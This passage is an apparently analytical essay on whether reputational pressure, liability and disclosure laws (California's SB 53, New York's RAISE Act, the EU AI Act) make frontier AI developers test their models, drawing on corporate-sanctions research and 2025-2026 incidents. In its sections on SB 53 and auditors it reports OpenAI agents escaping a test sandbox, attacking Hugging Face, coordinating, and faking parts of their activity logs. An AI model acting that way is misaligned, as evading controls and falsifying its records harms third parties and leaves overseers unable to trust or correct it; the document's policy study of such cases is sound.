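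Skilled AI researchers are scarce, which gives a developer's employees unusual power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The staff could evidently force a change in leadership, but they used that power to reverse a decision by the board, which was supposed to oversee him. Many employees also own shares or options, so they too lose when a sanction hurts the company.

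Investors can refuse to buy a developer's shares, which makes raising money more expensive. If the founders control the votes, investors have less influence once they have invested.

Rival developers understand better than almost anyone what a missing safety test means, and they have a reason to complain about it because the public may blame the whole industry for one company's disaster. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, found that Volkswagen's emissions-cheating scandal also reduced the American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and other German brands. But a rival can also respond to a careless release by lowering its own safety standards. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

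### The price of fraud and the price of pollution

Most of the good evidence on reputational sanctions comes from other industries. Economists usually estimate these sanctions by measuring how far a company's share price falls around the first report of misconduct, after adjusting for market-wide movements. They then subtract the fines, damages and other direct costs that investors should expect, and treat the remainder as the reputational loss. For example, if a $10 billion company's shares fall by 4% after the market adjustment, its investors have lost $400 million. If the expected legal costs are $100 million, the estimated reputational loss is $300 million.

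In *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud*, Karpoff and Lott (1993) applied this approach to 132 cases of alleged corporate fraud from 1978 to 1987. Fines and other court-imposed costs accounted for less than a tenth of the fall in share value, and Karpoff and Lott attributed most of the rest to reputation.

When a company has misstated its accounts, estimates of its reputational loss must also exclude the part of the share price fall that only removes the earlier inflation. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that the US securities regulator had pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. For every dollar of inflation, a company lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus 36 cents in expected legal penalties and $2.71 in lost reputation, which is more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

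*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' shares also fell, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. According to a summary by Mirova, an investment manager, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured share returns over two days around the first press report. The researchers could find the fine in only 148 cases, so the comparison covers less than a third of the sample.

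Public concern about the environment has grown since then, which might have changed the result. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study on the original period and on newer data. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the reputational penalties were still insignificant on average.

### Harm to trading partners and harm to strangers

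The usual explanation is that people punish a company when its misconduct suggests it might harm them. A supplier who learns that a customer has falsified its accounts will ask for payment in advance, because the customer may be unable to pay later. People who buy petrol from a company that polluted a distant river get the same petrol as before, so they have less reason to stop buying it.

Another possibility is that regulators already fine polluters so heavily that any reputational loss looks small by comparison. That could explain a low ratio of reputational loss to fines, but not why Brady and colleagues found no significant reputational loss. One could also object that studies of fraud and pollution differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, since they involve different companies, years and regulators.

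In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) addressed part of this objection by comparing different kinds of misconduct under the same British enforcement system. The authorities announced a case only when they imposed the penalty, so investors learned of the offence and the fine at the same time. Reputational losses averaged almost nine times the fines, but they occurred only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. When it had hurt third parties, share prices rose slightly, if they moved at all.

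This is good evidence that the distinction matters, at least for financial companies. It may be less sharp in AI, because customers can learn something about the product they use from an injury to a stranger. If a developer's agents break into another company's computers, businesses that let those agents into their own systems have reason to worry. None of these studies included a disaster on the scale that frontier developers warn about, and such a disaster could turn even people with no connection to the company against it.

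### How lawsuits inform the public

After an accident, customers usually can't tell whether the company was careless or unlucky. Jacob and Shapira (2022) argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that negligence suits help them find out. A court hearing a negligence claim has to investigate how the defendant behaved, and what it learns can reach customers, investors and the press. Strict liability does not require that investigation.

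Suppose two developers each have one serious accident, but one had tested its model thoroughly and the other had ignored its own staff's warnings. Strict liability would make both pay, and outsiders might see no difference between them. A negligence trial could clear the first and expose the second, which would then lose customers on top of paying damages. Jacob and Shapira argue, against the traditional view among economists, that negligence liability reduces the amount of dangerous activity, because customers learn which companies are risky and avoid them.

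*Informational Properties of Liability Regimes*, a formal analysis of the same question, adds the condition that the evidence about the defendant's conduct has to be good enough. Otherwise, a finding of fault adds noise and may mislead the public. This is a serious concern with frontier AI because experts still disagree about what careful testing involves.

The theory also depends on cases becoming public. *Garcia* settled before trial, and arbitration clauses can keep other disputes private. Jacob and Shapira therefore use their argument to reassess secret settlements, which may suit both parties but leave everyone else without a warning.

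A complaint can damage a developer's reputation long before a verdict. The Raine family's allegation of rushed testing, for example, has been public since 2025, although it remains unproven. Such publicity reaches people quickly but does not reliably distinguish careless developers from careful ones that have been sued.

### Models released before their safety documents

In 2025 several developers released important models without the documents that outsiders expected.

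| Model | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, as an "experimental" model | A short model card in mid-April; a fuller technical report in June |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card; OpenAI said that the model was not at the frontier |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | A model card on 20 August |

The reaction to Gemini 2.5 Pro came mostly from specialists and politicians. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking an international safety pledge it had made in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Its customers showed little sign of minding, and the Gemini app grew from about 400 million monthly users in May to about 650 million in October. The app might have grown faster if Google had published the model card on time, but any loss of users was too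 small to prevent rapid growth.

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI over Grok 4. Within a week of the release, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Federal officials had reportedly dropped xAI from a separate purchasing arrangement after Grok praised Hitler that July, but they signed a deal with the company in September. Investors put another $20 billion into xAI the following January.

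Both companies did better with later models. Google published a model card and a report on dangerous capabilities when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and xAI issued model cards with Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1. Criticism may have contributed, but EU rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, less than three weeks before the Grok 4 card appeared, and California passed its own disclosure law in September. The improvement is about what one would expect if the companies were preparing to comply with these rules.

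Disputes in 2026 have been less about whether a safety document exists than about whether the developer followed it. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI denied this. Such an accusation is harder for the public to judge than a missing document, because readers have to interpret the framework first. Some developers could not be accused of breaking a published framework because they had none. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

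### Rankings and voluntary promises

The Index is meant to supply the information that reputational sanctions depend on. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to make companies' safety practices "visible and comparable" to pressure them to improve. Seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute also campaigns for stricter AI laws, though the experts set the grades.

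In the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives Anthropic's score as 2.66 and xAI's as 0.65, on a scale where an A is worth 4. The grades are a poor substitute for an attestation because they cover governance and transparency as well as testing and, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, do not certify that any particular model is safe.

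The panel found that even the top-ranked companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic still ranked first, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A company can rank well by being better than its rivals even if all of them are getting worse.

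The average score in Stanford's transparency index also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall is artificial, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, two of which tied for last place with 14. But companies were also less willing to cooperate. Of those the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a transparency report in 2025, compared with 74% the year before.

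IBM's transparency score rose to 95, while Meta's fell from 60 to 31. If fear of a bad score strongly influenced developers, companies facing the same public should have moved in roughly the same direction. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's own priorities, not industry-wide incentives. The stricter scoring makes the size of each change unreliable, but the wide spread between companies supports this conclusion.

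Promises to governments have produced similarly uneven results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores reflect only what the companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero might still have good security. But outsiders can't reward precautions they don't know about, so undisclosed security would do little for its reputation.

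### The warning to SpaceX's investors

In May 2026, two former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits warned prospective SpaceX investors in a letter that xAI's safety record created "unpriced risks", according to *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI's Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX's IPO* (2026). SpaceX had acquired xAI in February and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The group also conceded that xAI had recently improved in some respects, such as by letting governments test more of its models before release.

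The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* (2026) reports that a SpaceX filing mentioned allegations that people had used the company's AI products to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some markets because of the resulting inquiries, as had already happened. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok in January.

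The offering went ahead three weeks after the letter and raised $75 billion, the most that SpaceX had reportedly hoped for. The shares then rose 20% in their trading debut (Wheatley, 2026, *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk's SpaceX pops 20%*). The letter did not stop investors from buying. It might have persuaded a few to stay away or pay less, but demand was too strong for anyone to detect such an effect.

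Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) explains that index funds, which hold whatever shares a published list contains, had to buy SpaceX shares within ten trading days. Dissatisfied shareholders also could not expect to change the company from within, because Elon Musk holds most of the votes. SpaceX said in its *S-1/A*, a draft prospectus, that it would rely on exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), whose members include public pension funds, objected to Musk's control and to provisions that would make it harder for shareholders to sue.

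Another investor group, SOC Investment Group, complained to the securities regulator four days after SpaceX's shares began trading. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that the group said SpaceX had failed to disclose the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger. Departures can themselves be a reputational sanction, but founders also leave after mergers for many other reasons.

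SpaceX's shares eventually fell below their $135 offer price, first in July and again in November. On 27 November they stood at $127.44, about 6% below it. These falls do not clearly vindicate the letter, even though xAI had received its failing grade early in July. Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price*, links the November fall to lenders' doubts about Musk's plan to put AI chips in orbit, and The News International's *SpaceX shares fall below IPO price amid AI compute concerns* (2026) adds talk of a merger with Tesla. The latter report also names Anthropic as a major SpaceX customer, which means the developer with the best safety grade was paying for computing from the owner of xAI, which had one of the worst.

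Grok's own finances are more informative than the share price, though still ambiguous. WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that in the first quarter of 2026, when the scandal over sexual images was at its height, subscription revenue from Grok and the social network X rose by $177 million while advertising revenue fell by $100 million. SpaceX blamed the fall on an overhaul of its advertising tools. Companies may also have been unwilling to advertise beside abusive images, and the published figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

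### Share prices and the ChatGPT boycott

Share prices so far provide little evidence of how investors react to AI safety failures. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares during the incidents of 2025, and a chatbot's mistakes are a small part of the news about a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot making a factual error about a telescope. But investors seem to have worried that Google was falling behind OpenAI, and that worry would encourage Google to release models faster.

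Even with more data, the usual method would be hard to apply because it requires an estimate of the legal penalties that investors expect. Nobody can estimate those well while courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. If a listed developer's market value fell by $20 billion after a death, the whole loss might reflect fear of lawsuits rather than damage to its reputation.

Users have shown more clearly what they will punish. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the US military's classified networks, just after the government had broken with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT, which had begun earlier over other political complaints, grew rapidly. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day, according to the analytics company Sensor Tower, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded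 free app in Apple's US store. Within days OpenAI added explicit limits on domestic surveillance to the contract, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

All the conditions for a reputational sanction were present. The contract was widely reported, OpenAI had clearly signed it, many users felt strongly about it, and a good alternative was free to download. But a one-day jump in removals does not show how many paying customers left or how many later returned. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round a month later. OpenAI changed the contract in response to the boycott but suffered no visible financial damage, perhaps because it gave way so quickly.

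It also had nothing to do with missing tests. A campaign over an unpublished safety evaluation would have to explain to users what the evaluation was for before asking them to leave.

### Cases where pressure changed conduct

OpenAI has given way to public criticism on other matters. In May 2024 it stopped using exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Press reports had exposed the agreements days earlier, and current staff were angry about them. This is one of the clearer cases of a purely reputational effect, because the change came quickly and no regulator had ordered it. The change also freed former employees to talk, which made later safety failures more likely to become public.

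The fight over OpenAI's corporate structure involved legal power as well as reputation. The company planned to free its business from the control of its founding nonprofit. In April 2025, more than 30 people, including nine former employees, sent a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene (Goldman, 2025). The next month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The letter may have mattered mainly because it was addressed to officials who could have gone to court to block the plan.

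Character.AI likewise barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after bereaved families sued and regulators began asking questions. Bad publicity and fear of liability would each have given the company a reason to do so.

Companies don't always keep the changes they make under pressure. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The AI Safety Index describes a similar reversal at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which all once banned military uses of their models. A company that changes its behaviour to calm its critics can change it back when the critics lose interest or when it is losing business to competitors.

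Governments have delayed releases more directly. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" in 2026 because the US government had asked for time to assess what the model could do. Customers have not yet made a developer withhold a frontier model until someone had tested it.

### Reputation in the three test cases

The user case should produce the largest reputational sanction. The victim was a customer, so other customers can imagine the same thing happening to them or their children. The chat logs link the injury to the company, and anyone can understand what went wrong. Parents and schools may well choose another chatbot. The people most at risk are less likely to leave, because they may be attached to the chatbot that is harming them. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that many other users also like the features that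 make it dangerous.

In the misuse case, the patients have no business relationship with the developer. Its ordinary customers lose nothing when a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, and some may value the model's hacking capabilities for testing their own defences. Hospitals and public bodies that buy AI are more likely to react, but those that use a free downloaded model have no subscription to cancel.

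In the internal-test case, the victim is also a stranger to the developer, and the model has no customers yet. The public may not hear of the incident unless the victim or the developer reports it. But the developer's existing business customers have more reason to care than a polluter's customers, because they depend on its ability to control its models. An attack on a company as central to the industry as Hugging Face also alarms researchers and rival developers, whose opinion affects hiring. Customers who wanted to leave would still need a way to tell whether other developers' test environments were safer.

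## Rules that apply before any harm

Customers who want to leave a careless developer need information to compare it with its rivals. A law can require every developer to supply that information and penalise any that doesn't. Officials can enforce such a law without waiting for an injury, a claimant or a public outcry. California, New York and the European Union have all adopted rules of this kind for frontier developers, but all three still let a developer release a model without independent approval.

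### What a rule can require

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can break into hospital networks. If the law makes the developer publish its test results, outside researchers may notice that a test is missing or that a result looks alarming. If the developer has to report to a regulator instead, it can include details that would help criminals if published, but customers learn nothing. An outside auditor may find the danger even if the developer missed or hid it.

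None of these duties stops the release. Hospital patients become safer only if the information persuades the developer to hold the model back, or leads someone else to pressure the developer. An official needs the power to block the release to stop a determined developer.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of its duties and all of its fines apply only to large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

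A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of the following ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
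- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The summary is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so people outside the company may not see it in time to object. The statute does not require the results to meet any level of safety. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still release the model.

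SB 53 makes a published framework enforceable. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework or for making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue for these fines. The law doesn't require an outside audit of compliance, but it protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report violations.

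There is little sign of enforcement so far. The cover page of California's suit against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53. The California Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

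### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was not catastrophic.

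One part of the definition might have covered the attack, because it requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that an independent investigation found OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The statute's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to bring out deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads it as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack. It would still be hard to prove that the faked logs materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

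Without a report, the state had to ask for the information. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. A broader reporting duty would have entitled the state to an account of the incident without a subpoena. The public might still have learned little, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary.

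An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI opposed both bills, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company has since asked the state to make SB 53 tougher.

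### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it cannot be enforced yet. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and covers companies that develop, deploy or operate frontier models in New York. Large developers must publish a framework and, when they release a model, a summary of their risk assessments, both similar to those under SB 53.

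New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but it defines these incidents almost exactly as California does. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore go unreported in New York too.

The main difference is that New York will have a specialised regulator, a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and must help fund the department's work. Registration mainly requires contact and ownership details, so it is not a safety check. But the department can write further rules, which may let New York correct a gap in the law without waiting for its legislature.

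New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones. The original version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer that fails to register can owe $1,000 a day. Davis Polk notes that the act forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but sets no penalty for them, although it penalises false claims about following a framework.

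The federal government could challenge both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that provided for lawsuits against state AI laws his administration considered too burdensome.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of such a model in the EU has some documentation duties, with exemptions for certain free and open-source models. Models with "systemic risk" face stricter rules, whether or not their weights are public. Kierans and colleagues explain that the act presumes a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this group. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations because of its abilities or reach.

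The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

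Under the code, a developer normally sends the EU's AI Office a report before releasing a model. The report describes the tests and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is closer to a safety attestation than anything the American laws require, because it covers a particular model and compares the results with stated criteria. But the developer chooses many of those criteria itself, and the public may see only a summary. The code also generally calls for independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

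The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. The Commission can later demand information, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Providers of models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. The power to fine is only four months old, so it is too early to judge how strictly the Commission will use it.

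| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, if they operate in New York | Providers of systemic-risk models, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| What is due by release | A public summary of risk assessments | A similar summary, plus registration | Technical documentation; under the code, a safety report to the AI Office |
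| Who checks | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new state office | The AI Office; usually outside evaluators under the code |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Release without independent approval? | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

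### Proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three federal proposals that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
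- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

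Requiring approval before a release is stricter than letting officials block one. Suppose a regulator needs eight weeks to evaluate a model that its developer wants to release tomorrow. Under an approval rule, the developer has to wait. If officials can only block releases, the developer can go ahead unless they intervene in time, and if it publishes the weights, no later order can bring them back. The disadvantage of an approval rule is that it also delays safe and useful models.

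Dario Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) resembles the SAFE AI Act in some respects. Amodei wants legislation requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would restrict internal deployment, which an approval rule for public releases would not cover. Amodei opposes a general pause.

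### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A large developer can afford a compliance department that a start-up can't, so it may gain from expensive rules. It can also influence which tests the law requires by offering the government its experts and advice.

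Supporters can reply that the rules could exempt small companies, as the revenue thresholds in California and New York largely do. The proposed waiting period would also constrain Anthropic, because a company with one of the strongest models has the most to gain from using it to build the next. The industry has also been divided over regulation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded Anthropic's support for SB 53, but two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. A comprehensive federal bill had not passed by mid-November, even with support from OpenAI and Anthropic (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

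This answers the claim that the plan is simply a way to keep out competitors, but developers could still capture the regulator later. The regulator would have to recruit people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the developers or used to. The government could reduce this risk by paying evaluators itself and limiting their financial ties to the companies they examine. Abandoning regulation would remove the risk, but would leave developers to decide how much testing is enough.

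### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that the choice between letting victims sue and setting rules in advance depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

**Knowledge.** Liability has an advantage over regulation when a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, because the company can choose the most effective precautions. Frontier developers know more about their own models than officials do. But nobody yet understands some of the worst risks, and fear of liability can discourage developers from investigating them. This factor therefore counts against detailed rules about which safeguards to use, but supports requiring developers to investigate risks and share what they find.

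The case for regulation is strongest when a developer is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages it might owe. The threat of damages could not give the earlier developer with $5 billion in assets enough reason to adopt the comprehensive safety programme, but a regulator could require it as a condition of release. A large developer can easily pay for an injury to one chatbot user, so a rule is much less necessary in that case.

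A developer may escape a lawsuit because victims don't know who harmed them or can't prove it. Suppose that testing costs $15 million and would reduce expected harm by $30 million, but victims recover their losses in only a third of cases. Testing would then save the developer only $10 million in expected damages, so the developer would have no financial reason to test. This problem is worst for crimes committed with downloaded models.

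**Administrative cost.** Courts spend money on a case only after somebody sues, while a regulator has to inspect safe companies as well as dangerous ones. With only a few frontier developers, inspection could still be cheap compared with the potential harm. If a regulator cost $200 million a year and each test produced a net gain of $15 million, it would have to prompt at least 14 tests a year to justify its budget. But moving the $5 billion developer from its basic safety programme to the comprehensive one would save society about $1.6 billion, enough to fund the regulator for eight years.

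For frontier AI, the factors favour advance rules most strongly when the possible harm is enormous or hard to trace, and favour liability for smaller, traceable injuries. Shavell expected many activities to need both. He thought that obeying a regulation should not automatically protect a company from being sued, since the company might then ignore every precaution the regulator had overlooked. SB 53 takes this approach by leaving other legal duties and remedies in place. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", beyond making the disclosures it requires.

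### Weil and Ramakrishnan on the role of regulation

Weil would rely mainly on liability, because developers that must pay for harm have a reason to look for precautions that regulators don't yet know to require.

Ramakrishnan once held a similar view, arguing in a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks these capabilities are appearing while scientific understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage. He thinks investigating the risks is perhaps the most urgent task in governing frontier AI, and wants the law to require developers to do it. Legislatures could instead impose extra damages on developers that failed to hire independent investigators, but he doubts this would be enough.

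The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A regulator can send inspectors into a laboratory without knowing which safeguards will work best, so Weil's argument about knowledge is a weak objection to a duty to investigate. It becomes stronger once the inspectors find something worrying, because officials must then decide whether the danger justifies stopping the release, and they could easily get that wrong. But if the alternative is to wait for a disaster that the developer couldn't pay for, deciding beforehand may still be better, even though a court could judge more accurately afterwards.

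### Rules that go out of date

The thresholds in the American laws are already a poor guide to which models are powerful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. If SB 53 counts operations in the same way, it did not require a release report for those models. Anthropic might still have to publish a framework because it had trained a larger model, but the framework would not include test results for the smaller ones.

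From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The EU's lower threshold covers more models, and the Commission can change it or designate particular models without new legislation. This flexibility makes the EU rules harder to evade but leaves developers less certain whether they will be covered.

A rule can also fail because companies treat it as paperwork. AI Frontiers warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce documents without making anything safer. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance coexisted with a habit of overlooking uncomfortable information. They see aviation as a better model, because developers of flight software must document their work so that regulators can audit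 it. They also argue that these requirements helped innovation by making liability more predictable, but offer little evidence.

### Fines smaller than the cost of testing

A fine deters a developer only if it exceeds what the developer saves by breaking the rule. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to commission a $15 million independent test, then skips it. SB 53 caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million, so the developer would be $14 million better off even if it were certain to be caught.

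The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million. A 5% chance of paying that would have an expected cost of $30 million, twice the price of the test. This assumes the Commission would impose the maximum, which it might reserve for the worst cases. In California, a court might count several violations, and the company would also suffer some bad publicity. But the state would have to prove 15 violations before its maximum fines equalled the cost of the test.

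An order not to release the model could cost the developer much more than these fines. The power to issue such orders therefore gives developers a reason to test, even if the government rarely uses it.

### Auditors with limited access

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how much an auditor's findings depend on its access. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, documented how OpenAI's agents had worked together, which outsiders could not have learned from OpenAI's public models. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

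An audit law would therefore have to give auditors a right to the relevant records and prevent developers from choosing only lenient auditors. There is good evidence from another industry that the second safeguard can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as just within the limit. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

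A model's ability to deceive people is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, so AI auditors may disagree in good faith about what they find. AI auditors are also few in number. AI Frontiers warns that state governments may lack the expertise to check the auditors' work, which is one argument for a single federal regulator.

### Foreign developers and open weights

A state can fine a foreign developer that does business there, but it may be unable to collect if the developer has no American assets. The revenue threshold also exempts a foreign laboratory that publishes powerful models but earns little. DeepSeek has not published a safety framework, but that does not prove it broke California's law, because it may not have trained a model large enough to be covered.

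The EU can order a foreign company to withdraw a model from its market, and American officials could be given a similar power. Such an order would work fairly well against a paid service, which needs customers and payment systems. It could also stop law-abiding businesses from using a downloaded model, but criminals would ignore it. Wiener told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because so many models are already free to download.

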